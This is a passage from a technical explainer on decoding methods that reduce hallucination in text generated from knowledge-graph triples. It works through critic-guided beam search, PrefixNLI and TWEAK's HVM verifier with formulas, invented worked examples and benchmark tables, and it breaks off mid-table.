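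If the program leaves the term out and adds up the scores, the critic's penalties accumulate word by word. Take two candidates of 20 words that the generator finds equally probable. For the first, the critic gives 0.90 after every word. For the second, it gives 0.99 after each of the first 19 words and 0.50 after the last, which suggests that the last word is an error. The first candidate ranks higher on the critic's final score alone (log 0.90 = −0.11 against log 0.50 = −0.69), but the second ranks higher on the sum (−2.11 against −0.88), because 20 small penalties add up to more than one large one. The sum also penalises longer texts, since every additional word adds a negative term. And if the critic detects a false word early in the text, it will probably keep giving low scores to everything after it, so the program counts the same error many times. In effect, the faithfulness weight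 then grows with the length of the text.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, also let partial texts compete, but they weight each step by the new score divided by the previous one, which supplies the missing denominator. TWEAK, by Qiu and colleagues, adds one faithfulness score to the log-probability of the whole candidate, so it does not add up penalties from successive steps either. Yang and Klein rescale the adjusted probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, which in theory is the same as dividing by the previous score. In practice, as *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out, a trained classifier's judgements at successive steps may be inconsistent, so the total used for rescaling differs from the previous score, and the discrepancies can build up.

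Lango and Dušek derive their formula for greedy search. They do not state whether their beam search version restores the term, rescales the probabilities or simply adds up the scores. The critic could therefore have influenced their beam search results more than λ = 0.25 suggests.

### Training the critic on unfinished texts

The critic is a multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa-base, with a small classifier on top. Every beginning of a human-written reference, from the first word to the full text, serves as a positive example of text that matches the triples. The negative examples have to be made up, and Lango and Dušek tried five ways of doing so. They illustrate these with the ship A-Rosa Luna, whose triples give its length as 125,800 millimetres and its power type as MTU Friedrichshafen. The reference mentions the engine before the length.

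| Critic | Source of the negative examples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random word ("base") | The last word gives way to a word from another reference for the same triples, or from a random sentence | The A-Rosa operated |
| Random sentence | A random sentence or word replaces part of the reference, and every beginning from that point on is negative | The Cruises Luna is |
| General model | One of the five likeliest next words according to a language model that does not see the triples | The A-Rosa Luna powers |
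| Generator's word | One of the five likeliest next words according to the generator itself | The A-Rosa Luna is supplied |
| Generator's text | The generator writes a whole text, and every beginning is negative from the first difference from the reference | The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long |

All five critics classified synthetic examples well, with accuracies from 92.0% to 98.4%. But during greedy decoding on WebNLG, the two critics trained on the generator's own words did not improve the automatic faithfulness score.

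Part of the explanation is that when one label is rare, a classifier can have high accuracy even if it identifies that label poorly. The critic trained on the generator's words had an accuracy of 92.0% but an F1 score of only 71.8%. If the F1 score is for one of the two labels, as it usually is, that label made up at most 18% of the examples, so always guessing the other label would have been right at least 82% of the time.

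The labels are probably the more serious problem. "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long" is entirely faithful to the triples, but it counts as a negative example because the reference begins with the engine. A critic trained on such examples learns to detect departures from one wording, so high accuracy is weak evidence that it detects hallucination. Randomly chosen words are better negative examples because the triples usually don't support them, although this method can also pick a correct alternative from another reference.

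*Making the Most of your Model* argues that a classifier for unfinished text should learn from model outputs, since its task is to predict a property of those outputs. Goyal and Durrett also improved accuracy on real errors by training on a generator's poor outputs. The generator's texts may well be the right training data for a critic, but only if the labels separate false claims from harmless rewording.

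Where the label changes also matters. In *KCTS*, Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) criticise the common practice of cutting texts at random places and giving each fragment the full text's label, because this marks a fragment as bad even if it ends before the hallucination. They label each word as good up to the first hallucinated one and bad from there on. The two methods in the table that use whole sentences or texts follow the same pattern.

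Choi and colleagues compared both kinds of classifier using the same word-by-word decoding. In conversations where each reply had to be based on a given passage, the classifier trained on their labels raised an automatic score for groundedness from 83.5 to 87.9 and BLEU from 11.7 to 12.7, but lowered a score for naturalness from 73.7 to 70.3. For news summaries, it raised a score for factual consistency from 71.4 to 85.1 and BLEU from 9.3 to 12.3.

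Even a well-trained critic has little to go on at the start of a text. The accuracy of the random-word critic is low for the first word or two, rises quickly and reaches a high level at about five words. Lango and Dušek therefore phase in the weight over the first five words (strictly, tokens):

$$\lambda_t = \min\left(\tfrac{t}{5},\, 1\right) \cdot \lambda$$

The critic's weight rises from a fifth of its full value at the first word to the full value at the fifth word, and stays there. In the Dublin example the next word is the fourth, so the weight would be 0.20 instead of 0.25, and "largest" would still have the higher score, −0.98 against −1.19. This warm-up gave better BLEU scores than a constant weight for almost every critic.

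Experiments with summaries confirm that short fragments are hard to judge. *PrefixNLI* reports an F1 score of 4.9 for an ordinary entailment model at detecting errors in fragments that cover less than a third of a sentence. Further training on fragments raised this to 27.0, which is still poor. A warm-up limits the damage from such misjudgements, but it also gives the critic the least influence over the opening words, on which the rest of the text depends.

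### Results on WebNLG

The generator in these experiments was BART-base, which is smaller than the BART-large that Qiu and colleagues used for TWEAK. Lango and Dušek measured faithfulness with a score between 0 and 1 based on natural language inference (the NLI score). For a sample of 100 inputs, five experts in language technology also looked for major hallucinations, meaning facts that the triples do not support. The last column gives the share of texts in which they found one.

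| Critic | Greedy: BLEU | Greedy: NLI score | Beam of 5: BLEU | Beam of 5: NLI score | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.09 | 0.841 | 47.57 | 0.852 | 40% |
| Random word | 45.48 | 0.855 | 47.75 | 0.886 | 30% |
| Random sentence | 44.90 | 0.868 | 46.06 | 0.898 | 29% |
| General model | 45.44 | 0.859 | 46.56 | 0.881 | 29% |
| Generator's word | 45.41 | 0.834 | 49.04 | 0.866 | 37% |
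| Generator's text | 45.59 | 0.839 | 43.74 | 0.861 | 37% |

With greedy search, the critic improves faithfulness and loses almost no output quality. The random-sentence critic has the highest NLI score, and its gain of 0.027 is statistically significant, while its loss of 0.19 BLEU points is not. The random-word critic raises both NLI and BLEU. About 46% of the test inputs come from categories absent from the training data, and on these the random-sentence critic also raises the NLI score, from 0.783 to 0.820. On familiar categories the score rises from 0.889 to 0.909.

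With a beam of five, this critic raises the NLI score by 0.046 and lowers BLEU by 1.51 points, both larger changes than with greedy decoding. The choice of critic also affects BLEU much more, with scores ranging from 43.74 to 49.04, whereas the greedy scores all lie within 0.7 points of one another. This spread could come from the accumulation of low critic scores or from the wider search, which gives any critic more alternatives to choose from, and the experiment does not separate the two. The random-word critic again gives the better trade-off, with about three quarters of the largest NLI gain and no loss of BLEU.

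The critics rewrote many texts, although BLEU, which measures overlap with the reference texts, changed little. The random-word critic altered 66.3% of the greedy outputs and the random-sentence critic 72.8%, while DataTuner's reranker changed 10.3% of WebNLG outputs. On average, the two critics added and removed about five words per text. Changing one word changes the input to every later step, so a critic can also alter later words indirectly. Many of the changes must have done more than remove major hallucinations, since these affected 40% of the original texts in the human sample.

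### What the human check adds

The experts judged 600 texts, one from each of the six systems for every input, without knowing which system had written which. The random-word critic reduced the number of texts with major hallucinations from 40 to 30. The reduction was larger for inputs with more facts, at 15.3 percentage points for three or more triples and 20 points for five or more. With only 100 inputs, a difference of ten texts could be partly luck, since it is about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of texts are treated as independent samples. More convincingly, three critics with different training data all reduced the rate to 29% or 30%, while the two that had not improved the greedy NLI score reduced it only to 37%.

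The same check gives limited reassurance about quality. Omissions fell from 25% to 20% with the random-word critic but rose to 27% with the random-sentence critic. Disfluent texts, those with grammatical errors or awkward phrasing, fell from 20% to 17% with the random-word critic and 11% with the random-sentence critic. To test consistency, one expert judged 60 texts that a different expert had already judged. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.88 for omissions and 0.68 for major hallucinations, but only 0.07 for disfluency and 0.19 for minor hallucinations, mostly misspelled names. The disfluency figures are therefore almost no evidence that the critic maintains or improves fluency. The experts also ranked the six texts for each input, and the random-word critic had the best average rank, 3.38 against 3.61 for the generator alone.

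### Conversations and newer generators

The trade-off is plainer on OpenDialKG, where Lango and Dušek treated each utterance as a text for its triples and ignored the earlier conversation. The random-word critic raised the NLI score from 0.748 to 0.796 but lowered BLEU from 11.74 to 9.67, about a sixth. The random-sentence critic raised both slightly, to 0.754 and 11.88, and the other three critics lowered both. Lango and Dušek report that their own reading of the outputs did not confirm a drop in quality. BLEU is a crude guide here, because a reply can be phrased in many ways and even the generator without a critic scores below 12. The results are also hard to compare directly with those on WebNLG, because λ was four times as large.

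Word-level checking can also work with more recent generators with little loss of output quality, at least in summarization. *PrefixNLI* lowers a word's score only if its entailment model gives the text up to and including that word a probability *p* of entailment below 0.5. The adjustment is λ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 0.5 and increasingly negative below it. Beam search adds up the adjusted scores, but mild doubts cannot accumulate because probabilities above 0.5 leave the score unchanged. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters on XSum, the share of summary sentences that a separate checking model found supported rose from 76.2% to 82.4%, while ROUGE-L fell from 14.3 to 14.1. On CNN/DailyMail, the share rose from 80.1% to 85.8% and ROUGE-L from 18.9 to 19.0.

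## Ranking beam candidates by what is written and what would follow

The critic and *PrefixNLI* score only the words already in the text. TWEAK (Think While Effectively Articulating Knowledge) also scores a provisional ending. Qiu and colleagues published the method in the Findings of NAACL in June 2024. They tried it first with an existing NLI model as the verifier, then with one they trained for the purpose.

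### The scoring rule

TWEAK is a beam search with a different score. At step *t*, each one-word extension of a partial text is a candidate, *y*₍≤ₜ₎, and the generator completes it greedily. Qiu and colleagues call the words written so far the backward hypothesis and the provisional future text the forward hypothesis, *y*_f. (In NLI, the hypothesis is the text whose support is in question, and the premise is the text that may support it.) The candidate's score is

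$$f = \log p(y_{\le t} \mid x) + \alpha \left[ w_t \, h(x, y_{\le t}) + (1 - w_t) \, h(x, y_f) \right]$$

Here *h* is the verifier's score for a hypothesis, α is the faithfulness weight, and *w*ₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the backward hypothesis's share of the faithfulness score. On WebNLG, Qiu and colleagues used a beam of four and set α to 8.

The program recomputes the faithfulness term at each step, so penalties do not accumulate. At the last step nothing is left to complete, so the verifier scores the whole text and the rule becomes the formula for reranking finished candidates. TWEAK in effect reranks provisionally completed texts at every step.

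The variants differ in the verifier and in *w*ₜ:

| Variant | Verifier | Backward hypothesis | Forward hypothesis | Weight *w*ₜ on the backward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI-B | Existing NLI model | Words so far | Not used | 1 |
| NLI-F | Existing NLI model | Not used | Words so far plus completion | 0 |
| NLI-B+F | Existing NLI model | Words so far | Words so far plus completion | Share of the text already written |
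| HVM | Model trained for the task | Words so far | Completion only | Share of the text already written |

The NLI variants join all the triples into one premise and use the model's entailment score as *h*, ignoring its separate scores for "neutral" and "contradiction". This fits the definition of faithfulness, because an unsupported addition, which is neutral towards the triples, should count against a candidate just as a contradiction does. NLI-F has the same form as the lookahead rule that Wan and colleagues used for news summaries, but with a different scorer.

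### One step in numbers

This example reuses the triple (Ireland, largest city, Dublin), and the text so far is "Dublin is Ireland's". The generator's probabilities are those from the critic example: 0.48 for "capital", 0.38 for "largest" and 0.08 for "biggest". The entailment scores here are invented.

| Next word | Log-probability | Greedy completion | Backward score | Forward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
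| capital | −0.73 | Dublin is Ireland's capital city | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| largest | −0.97 | Dublin is Ireland's largest city | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| biggest | −2.53 | Dublin is Ireland's biggest city | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The backward scores are low for all three words because "Dublin is Ireland's largest" is not yet a statement that the triple could entail. The forward scores separate the true claim from the unsupported one. Each candidate has four of its five words in place, so *w*ₜ is 0.8 in the mixed variant. For "largest", the faithfulness score is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.31. Multiplying this by 8 and adding −0.97 gives a total of 1.51. The totals can be above zero because they are no longer log-probabilities.

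| Next word | Beam search | NLI-B | NLI-F | NLI-B+F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | −0.73 | −0.49 | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| largest | −0.97 | 0.23 | 6.63 | 1.51 |
| biggest | −2.53 | −1.33 | 5.07 | −0.05 |

With a beam of two, ordinary beam search keeps "capital" and "largest", in that order. NLI-B reverses the order, but "capital" stays in the beam and could still rank first later. NLI-F and NLI-B+F replace "capital" with "biggest", which has a sixth of its probability under the generator. At α = 8, a candidate whose entailment score is 0.9 higher than another's gains 7.2 on it, enough to rank above a word that is over a thousand times as probable under the generator.

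The lookahead can also penalise a harmless word. "Dublin is the" contains no false claim and could continue as "largest city in Ireland". But if the generator's greedy completion is "capital of Ireland", the forward score is low, and the candidate may drop out of the beam before it can become the faithful sentence. This happens because the verifier scores only one ending for each candidate, and the search might never have chosen that ending.

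For summarization, Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, also complete partial beams greedily and score them with an NLI model, using the news article as the premise. They found the opposite problem. Their generator, BART-base, tended to complete different beginnings with similar words, so the NLI model had little basis for telling the candidates apart. They therefore directed the generator's attention, during the completion, to the parts of the article most relevant to the words already written. An input of a few triples is much shorter than a news article, so this problem may be milder for TWEAK.

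### Shifting the mix as the text grows

In NLI-B+F and HVM, the backward score's weight, *w*ₜ, is the number of words written divided by the length of the provisionally finished text. For a 20-word text, it is 0.1 after two words, 0.5 after ten and 0.9 after 18. Qiu and colleagues call this dynamic aggregation. A two-word fragment contains almost nothing a verifier could check, so the completion gets most of the weight. Near the end, the text is almost complete, so the completion adds little.

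The critic's warm-up addresses the same weakness by reducing the verifier's influence over the opening words, and Sridhar and Visser skip verification until a partial summary reaches a minimum length. Under both rules, the generator chooses the first words largely or entirely on its own. Dynamic aggregation instead keeps the verifier at full weight from the first word and changes only the text that it scores.

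Sridhar and Visser's rule also differs from TWEAK's in that it averages the entailment probability with the probability of each new word and adds the result to a running total, so early entailment probabilities stay in the score. Four annotators rated the faithfulness of 50 summaries from 1 to 5, and the method averaged 3.48 against 3.37 for plain beam search. Sridhar and Visser report a significant advantage over two other methods, but not over beam search.

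Qiu and colleagues tested dynamic aggregation by removing it from NLI-B+F on WebNLG. Without it, BLEU fell a further 2.63 points with BART, to 48.99, and 12.21 points with T5, to 39.50. METEOR fell 1.34 points with BART and 2.21 with T5. Faithfulness also declined, with the FactKB score for T5 dropping 0.79 points. They conclude that the verifier should rely on the forward hypothesis early and the backward hypothesis late, because scores for incomplete text are noisy.

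The size of the fall with T5 suggests that something else contributed. A fixed mix of the two scores should give a BLEU between those of NLI-B and NLI-F, which were 44.96 and 53.51 with T5 and 49.68 and 52.02 with BART. Without dynamic aggregation, BLEU was below both values for both generators. Qiu and colleagues do not specify what replaced the moving weights. If they simply added the two scores, the verifier's maximum influence would have doubled, and part of the loss would come from the heavier faithfulness weight rather than the timing. The ablation is good evidence that the combination needs careful weighting, but weaker evidence for this particular schedule.

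Combining NLI-B and NLI-F also does not always give more faithful text than using one of them alone. On WebNLG, NLI-B was the most faithful of the three NLI variants with BART, NLI-F was the most faithful with T5, and NLI-B+F ranked second with both models.

### Why an ordinary NLI model is a poor verifier

The NLI model in these experiments, from Nie and colleagues (2020), was trained on complete texts and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. This affects the ranking because only some of the candidates at a given step already form a complete sentence. "Dublin is a city" is complete and the triple supports it, while "Dublin is Ireland's largest" is unfinished and would probably score much lower, although nothing is wrong with it. Backward scoring may therefore favour wording that quickly completes a simple statement over more informative wording that takes longer to finish. This could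 be one reason why NLI-B had the lowest BLEU of all the variants on WebNLG with both generators.

Completing the sentence solves this problem, but the premise causes another. Joining all the triples together loses the link between each claim and the triple that should support it. If the input has five triples and the hypothesis makes four correct claims and one false one, the model has to find the false claim and let it outweigh the rest, and its single score does not show which triple is involved. All the names in the false claim may also occur somewhere in the premise, and Falke and colleagues suspected that such overlap misleads NLI models.

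NLI models also tend to lose accuracy when they are used to judge faithfulness. For example, Sridhar and Visser scored how strongly XSum articles entailed 2,000 of their reference summaries, and grouped the summaries by whether they contained entities that the article did not support. The average score was 0.243 for summaries with such entities and 0.433 for those without, but many of those without also got low scores.

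### A verifier trained on altered facts

Qiu and colleagues therefore trained their own hypothesis verification model, which they abbreviate as HVM. Its training data, called FATE (Fact-Aligned Textual Entailment), came from the 18,102 training pairs of WebNLG. For each pair, OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 carried out two edits:

1. It changed one of the triples so that it became false. The prompt's examples include turning (Aarhus Airport, location, Tirstrup) into (Aarhus Airport, birthday, Tirstrup).
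2. It rewrote the human-written description to match the new triple, with as few changes as possible, and marked the words it had changed.

Each instance thus has the original triples and text, an altered version of both, and tags that tie the changed words to one triple.

To imitate decoding, the training program cuts each description at a random point into a backward hypothesis (the text before the cut) and a forward hypothesis (the text after it). A hypothesis counts as unsupported if it comes from the altered description and contains at least one marked word, and as supported otherwise. For example, if the altered text is "Dublin is Ireland's national capital", with "national capital" marked, a cut after "Ireland's" makes only the forward hypothesis unsupported, while a cut after "national" makes both unsupported. Unlike the labels for critics trained on the generator's own words, a label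 in FATE changes only where the altered fact appears in the wording.

The verifier is the language model RoBERTa with a biaffine layer on top. RoBERTa reads all the triples and both hypotheses in one pass, which takes less computation than running an NLI model on each hypothesis. The verifier then averages the word vectors within each triple and each hypothesis to get a single vector for each. For every pair of a triple and a hypothesis, the biaffine layer estimates the probability that the label is "supported". The result is a table with one row for each triple and one column for each hypothesis. Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the correct label in every cell.

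The score of a hypothesis is the average of the logarithms in its column:

$$\text{HVM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{x_i \in x} \log P(\text{supported} \mid x_i, y)$$

In this example with made-up probabilities, the text so far is "John E Blaha, born in" and the greedy completion is "Houston on 26 August 1942, was a fighter pilot".

| Triple | Backward: supported | Forward: supported |
|---|---|---|
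| (John E Blaha, occupation, fighter pilot) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| (John E Blaha, place of birth, San Antonio) | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| (John E Blaha, date of birth, 26 August 1942) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Average log-probability | −0.03 | −1.02 |

Five of the 14 words are written, so *w*ₜ is 0.36 and the faithfulness score is 0.36 × (−0.03) + 0.64 × (−1.02), or about −0.67. With α = 8, the candidate loses 5.3 points of log-probability because of a city that is not yet in the text.

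Because the score is an average, one false claim lowers it less when the input is long. A single cell with a probability of 0.05 lowers the score of its hypothesis by 3.0 if the input has one triple, by 1.0 if it has three and by 0.4 if it has seven, the most in WebNLG. HVM's lead over the NLI variant in faithfulness nevertheless grew with the number of triples. The same α also affects the two verifiers differently. If the NLI model's entailment score is a probability, α = 8 can shift a candidate by at most 8 points. A log-probability has no lower limit, so HVM can in principle rule out a candidate entirely.

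A hypothesis that does not mention a triple counts as supported by it, so HVM is not trained to penalise candidates that leave out facts. This is in line with the definition of faithfulness. It is less clear how well HVM can detect a claim that is unrelated to any triple, such as the statement that Blaha flew on the Space Shuttle. Every error in FATE starts as a change to one of the input triples, and the table has no row for claims unrelated to all of them. An NLI model with the joined premise should in principle score such an addition as neutral.

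Some of FATE's errors are also cruder than those of a fine-tuned generator. One edited sentence in the prompt gives an airport a "death date", which BART or T5 would be unlikely to write. Goyal and Durrett's paraphrase results showed how far accuracy can fall between artificial errors and real ones. This mismatch may have contributed to HVM's weaker results outside WebNLG, where the best NLI variant scored higher on FactKB in every test.

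### Where each verifier raises its alarms

Qiu and colleagues recorded the relative position in the text where each verifier judged a hypothesis unsupported, using BART on WebNLG. HVM rejected more forward hypotheses than backward ones throughout the text, and almost no backward ones at the start. NLI-B+F instead rejected more backward hypotheses, with a bump in the first part of the text.

The NLI pattern arises because the model was trained on complete sentences. The backward hypothesis is most fragmentary at the beginning, so low entailment scores are concentrated there. Many of these low scores must be false alarms, since a text of two or three words can hardly contain a hallucination.

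HVM's pattern goes back to the way text-davinci-003 altered the facts. The counts of distinct items in FATE show which parts of the triples changed:

| Distinct items | Original facts | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 423 | 432 |
| Relations | 235 | 1,666 |
| Objects | 1,499 | 3,118 |
| Triples | 922 | 7,368 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude from their statistics that most changes affect the object, followed by the relation. That order is uncertain, because the table counts different values rather than edits, and every example in the prompt for altering triples changes the relation. But the model clearly introduced few new subjects. English sentences usually start with the subject and end with the object, so the altered words tend to come late.

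When the altered words come late in a description, the random cut usually leaves them in the forward hypothesis. For example, if the last two words of a 20-word description (the average length in FATE) are altered, 18 of the 19 possible cuts put both words in the forward hypothesis, and the other puts one in each hypothesis. The forward hypothesis is therefore unsupported for every cut, and the backward hypothesis for only one. A model trained on many such examples learns to predict errors in the text to come rather than in the text so far, particularly when the text so far is short.

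This bias is partly useful. Dynamic aggregation gives the forward score most of the weight early on, so a warning about the likely completion can steer the search away before the false words enter the text. But the bias probably also makes errors in the opening words harder to detect, such as the wrong person or company. Qiu and colleagues suggest spreading the alterations more evenly over subjects, relations and objects, and adding swaps of subject and object.

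They describe the alarms as possible hallucinations, and the recorded positions are where the verifiers raised them. Nobody checked which alarms were correct, so the comparison gives little evidence about where in a sentence BART actually makes mistakes.

### A footballer, a club and a national team

In an example from the WebNLG test set, HVM acts on a false claim before it is written. The input has five triples about people and clubs connected with the footballer Aleksandr Chumakov, including (Aleksandr Chumakov, club, Soviet Union national football team). With BART as the generator, both ordinary beam search and NLI-B+F wrote that the club FC Torpedo Moscow is affiliated with the Soviet Union national football team. No triple supports this; the generator had transferred the player's link with the national team to his club.

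Around the 40th decoding step, the text HVM was checking was still correct. It named the club and its manager, Valery Petrakov, and a new sentence had begun with "The club is". The provisional completion continued with "affiliated with". HVM labelled this completion as unsupported by the triple about Chumakov and the national team, and the search went in another direction. NLI-B+F also scored a completion at each step, so lookahead alone was not enough. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the table, which compares the claim with each triple separately. The joined premise contains the club, the national team and the word "club", so a model that relies on shared words could easily take the claim as supported.

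The margin may have been narrow. Suppose the full text is 50 words long and HVM gives the failing triple a probability of 0.05 and the other four 0.95. At the 40th word the forward score has a weight of only 0.2, so the alarm lowers the candidate's score by about 0.9 points of log-probability compared with a clean completion. That drops it below a rival only if the generator assigns it less than 2.6 times the rival's probability. At the tenth word, the same alarm would have overcome a ratio of about 43. Dynamic aggregation weakens the lookahead towards the end of a text and gives more weight to the backward score, on which HVM raises fewer alarms.

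With T5 as the generator, both verifiers also corrected the sentence that wrongly named Costa Crociere as the parent of Carnival Corporation. The NLI variant's sentence gets the ownership right but leaves it unclear which company is in Genoa, whereas HVM's places Costa Crociere there, as the triples do. Swapped subjects and objects are among the errors that Qiu and colleagues still want to add to FATE, so HVM handled a type of error that its training had not specifically covered. Qiu and colleagues chose these few examples to illustrate the method, so they cannot show how often a verifier makes such corrections or spoils a correct sentence.

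## Measured gains and losses across datasets, models and input sizes

Qiu and colleagues tested every TWEAK variant with both generators on the full test sets of all three datasets. On WebNLG, the HVM variant gained two points or more on FactKB and lost one to two points of BLEU. On the other two datasets, the most faithful variants gained more on FactKB but lost far more BLEU. The averages in the paper's abstract do not reflect this difference.

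### Settings

TWEAK did not always use the same beam size as the ordinary beam search it competed with, and its faithfulness weight α varied too.

| Dataset | Generator | Beam size, beam search | Beam size, TWEAK | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | BART-large | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| WebNLG | T5-large | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| TekGen | BART-large | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| TekGen | T5-large | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| GenWiki | BART-large | 5 | 5 | 8 |
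| GenWiki | T5-large | 3 | 3 | 2 |

On WebNLG, T5 used a wider beam with TWEAK than without it, and BART used a narrower one. Widening the beam raises FactKB even without a verifier. T5's score, for example, rises from 30.14 with greedy search to 31.29 with a beam of three. A small part of T5's measured gain may therefore come from the fourth candidate, while BART's measured gain is probably slightly too low.

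Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing α on validation data to get the desired balance between faithfulness and quality. For T5, they lowered α from 8 to 1 or 2 on datasets other than WebNLG, so any difference between BART and T5 on TekGen and GenWiki combines the effects of the generator and of α.

The WebNLG baselines look sound. Qiu and colleagues followed the training recipe of Ribeiro and colleagues and, with ordinary beam search, got BLEU scores of 54.23 for BART-large and 58.93 for T5-large. Ribeiro and colleagues had reported 54.72 and 59.70. The differences of 0.49 and 0.77 give a rough idea of how much BLEU varies when two teams train the same model for the same task.

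### WebNLG

The numbers in brackets are changes from beam search. The last column divides the BLEU lost by the FactKB gained.

| Generator | Decoding | FactKB | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEU lost per FactKB point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Greedy | 27.74 | 51.30 | 94.20 | |
| BART | Beam search | 28.91 | 54.23 | 94.35 | |
| BART | NLI-F | 30.46 (+1.55) | 52.02 (−2.21) | 94.20 (−0.15) | 1.43 |
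| BART | NLI-B | 30.59 (+1.68) | 49.68 (−4.55) | 94.12 (−0.23) | 2.71 |
| BART | NLI-B+F | 30.47 (+1.56) | 51.62 (−2.61) | 94.19 (−0.16) | 1.67 |
| BART | HVM | 31.34 (+2.43) | 53.14 (−1.09) | 94.25 (−0.10) | 0.45 |
| T5 | Greedy | 30.14 | 57.71 | 94.84 | |
| T5 | Beam search | 31.29 | 58.93 | 94.86 | |
| T5 | NLI-F | 33.03 (+1.74) | 53.51 (−5.42) | 94.39 (−0.47) | 3.11 |
| T5 | NLI-B | 31.49 (+0.20) | 44.96 (−13.97) | 93.93 (−0.93) | About 70 |
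| T5 | NLI-B+F | 32.71 (+1.42) | 51.71 (−7.22) | 94.19 (−0.67) | 5.08 |
| T5 | HVM | 33.34 (+2.05) | 57.31 (−1.62) | 94.68 (−0.18) | 0.79 |

HVM is the best TWEAK variant on every measure with both generators. Its FactKB gain is about twice that of beam search over greedy search, which is 1.17 points with BART and 1.15 with T5. HVM lowers BLEU by 1.09 points with BART and 1.62 with T5, roughly double the gap between the two teams' baselines. With T5, its BLEU is slightly below even that of greedy search.

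The NLI variants do worse with T5 than with BART. NLI-B+F raises FactKB by about the same amount with both generators but lowers BLEU nearly three times as much with T5. With T5, NLI-B lowers BLEU by almost a quarter from the baseline and raises FactKB by only 0.20 points.

The loss per point of gain is a simple way to compare variants:

$$r = \frac{\text{BLEU}_{\text{beam}} - \text{BLEU}_{\text{TWEAK}}}{\text{FactKB}_{\text{TWEAK}} - \text{FactKB}_{\text{beam}}}$$

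For HVM with BART this is 1.09 / 2.43 = 0.45. The rate has several limits:

- A point of BLEU and a point of FactKB are different units, as Qiu and colleagues warned in the first version of the paper, so a rate below 1 does not mean that the trade is a good one.
- It becomes unstable when the gain is small. The figure of 70 for NLI-B mainly reflects a gain close to zero.
- It describes one value of α, and another value could give a different rate.
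- It is best for comparing variants on the same dataset with the same generator, since typical BLEU and FactKB scores differ a great deal between datasets.

The same outputs differ much less on BERTScore than on BLEU. With T5, all six decoding methods score within 0.93 points of one another on BERTScore, but their BLEU scores span almost 14 points. A loss of a few tenths of a point on BERTScore can therefore accompany a large loss on BLEU.

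Qiu and colleagues give no significance tests for these scores. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimate from simulations based on English–German translation systems that a test set of 2,000 sentences has about a 75% chance of detecting a true difference of one BLEU point. TWEAK's WebNLG test set has 3,724 examples, so if BLEU varies about as much in knowledge-to-text generation as in translation, HVM's BLEU losses are probably real. There is no comparable estimate for FactKB.

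The WebNLG scores also combine categories that appear in the training data (seen) with those that don't (unseen). Ribeiro and colleagues' BART-large model scored 63.45 BLEU on seen categories and 43.97 on unseen ones, and HVM could also do worse on unseen categories. TekGen and GenWiki are better tests of how well HVM's gains generalize.

### TekGen and GenWiki

Researchers still use both TekGen and GenWiki. *Factual and Edit-Sensitive Graph-to-Sequence Generation via Graph-Aware Adaptive Noising*, a 2026 paper on generating text from graphs, lists about 6.3 million pairs and 50,800 relations in TekGen, and 287 relations in the "fine" part of GenWiki. Qiu and colleagues' TekGen training data contain only about 1,000 relations and 34,000 distinct triples, so their TekGen results cover a small part of the dataset.

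BLEU scores are lower on these datasets even with ordinary beam search, partly because the references match the triples less closely. In *Ontology-Free General-Domain Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation Dataset Synthesis* (2024), five people checked 30 pairs of triples and text from each of several datasets, and GPT-4o checked 1,000. The TekGen and GenWiki texts omitted more of the triples than the WebNLG texts did, and they contained a relatively large amount of information that could not be inferred from the triples.

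Each cell gives FactKB first and BLEU second.

| Decoding | TekGen, BART | TekGen, T5 | GenWiki, BART | GenWiki, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 9.44 / 22.42 | 9.12 / 21.09 | 13.69 / 30.31 | 14.22 / 30.45 |
| Beam search | 11.57 / 21.34 | 11.64 / 21.35 | 14.24 / 37.48 | 14.67 / 37.25 |
| NLI-F | 14.77 / 15.92 | 16.51 / 8.57 | 18.97 / 24.61 | 25.22 / 12.65 |
| NLI-B | 12.80 / 20.22 | 12.12 / 19.98 | 16.48 / 31.08 | 23.78 / 18.25 |
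| NLI-B+F | 15.20 / 17.57 | 15.86 / 10.66 | 19.51 / 25.54 | 29.57 / 11.53 |
| HVM | 13.24 / 19.26 | 13.44 / 21.51 | 15.72 / 29.52 | 17.54 / 30.62 |

HVM's FactKB gains range from 1.48 to 2.87 points, similar to those on WebNLG, but the loss in output quality varies much more. On TekGen with T5, HVM gains 1.80 FactKB points and scores 21.51 on BLEU, against 21.35 for beam search. This is the only one of the 24 combinations of variant, generator and dataset in which TWEAK does not lower BLEU. However, METEOR still falls by 1.36 points and BERTScore by 1.05. On GenWiki, HVM loses 7.96 BLEU points with BART and 6.63 with T5, about as much as beam search gained over greedy search.

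On TekGen and GenWiki, the most faithful variant is always an NLI variant. Its FactKB score exceeds HVM's by 15% with BART and 23% with T5 on TekGen, and by 24% and 69% on GenWiki. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the NLI model's training on other kinds of data, which should make it more robust on unfamiliar text.

The loss in quality is severe, especially with T5. On GenWiki, NLI-B+F with T5 doubles FactKB from 14.67 to 29.57 but cuts BLEU by more than two thirds, from 37.25 to 11.53. BLEU falls this far even though α was only 2, which probably limits the shift at any one step to two points of log-probability. But the search permanently drops candidates at each step, so small shifts can add up to a text that the generator would have rated as very unlikely.

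Qiu and colleagues conclude that HVM strikes a better balance between faithfulness and quality. They support this by comparing HVM with the most faithful NLI variant in each case, and HVM does always have the higher BLEU. On GenWiki with BART, however, NLI-B, the variant that scores only the words already written, beats HVM on all four measures:

| GenWiki, BART | FactKB | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
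|---|---|---|---|---|
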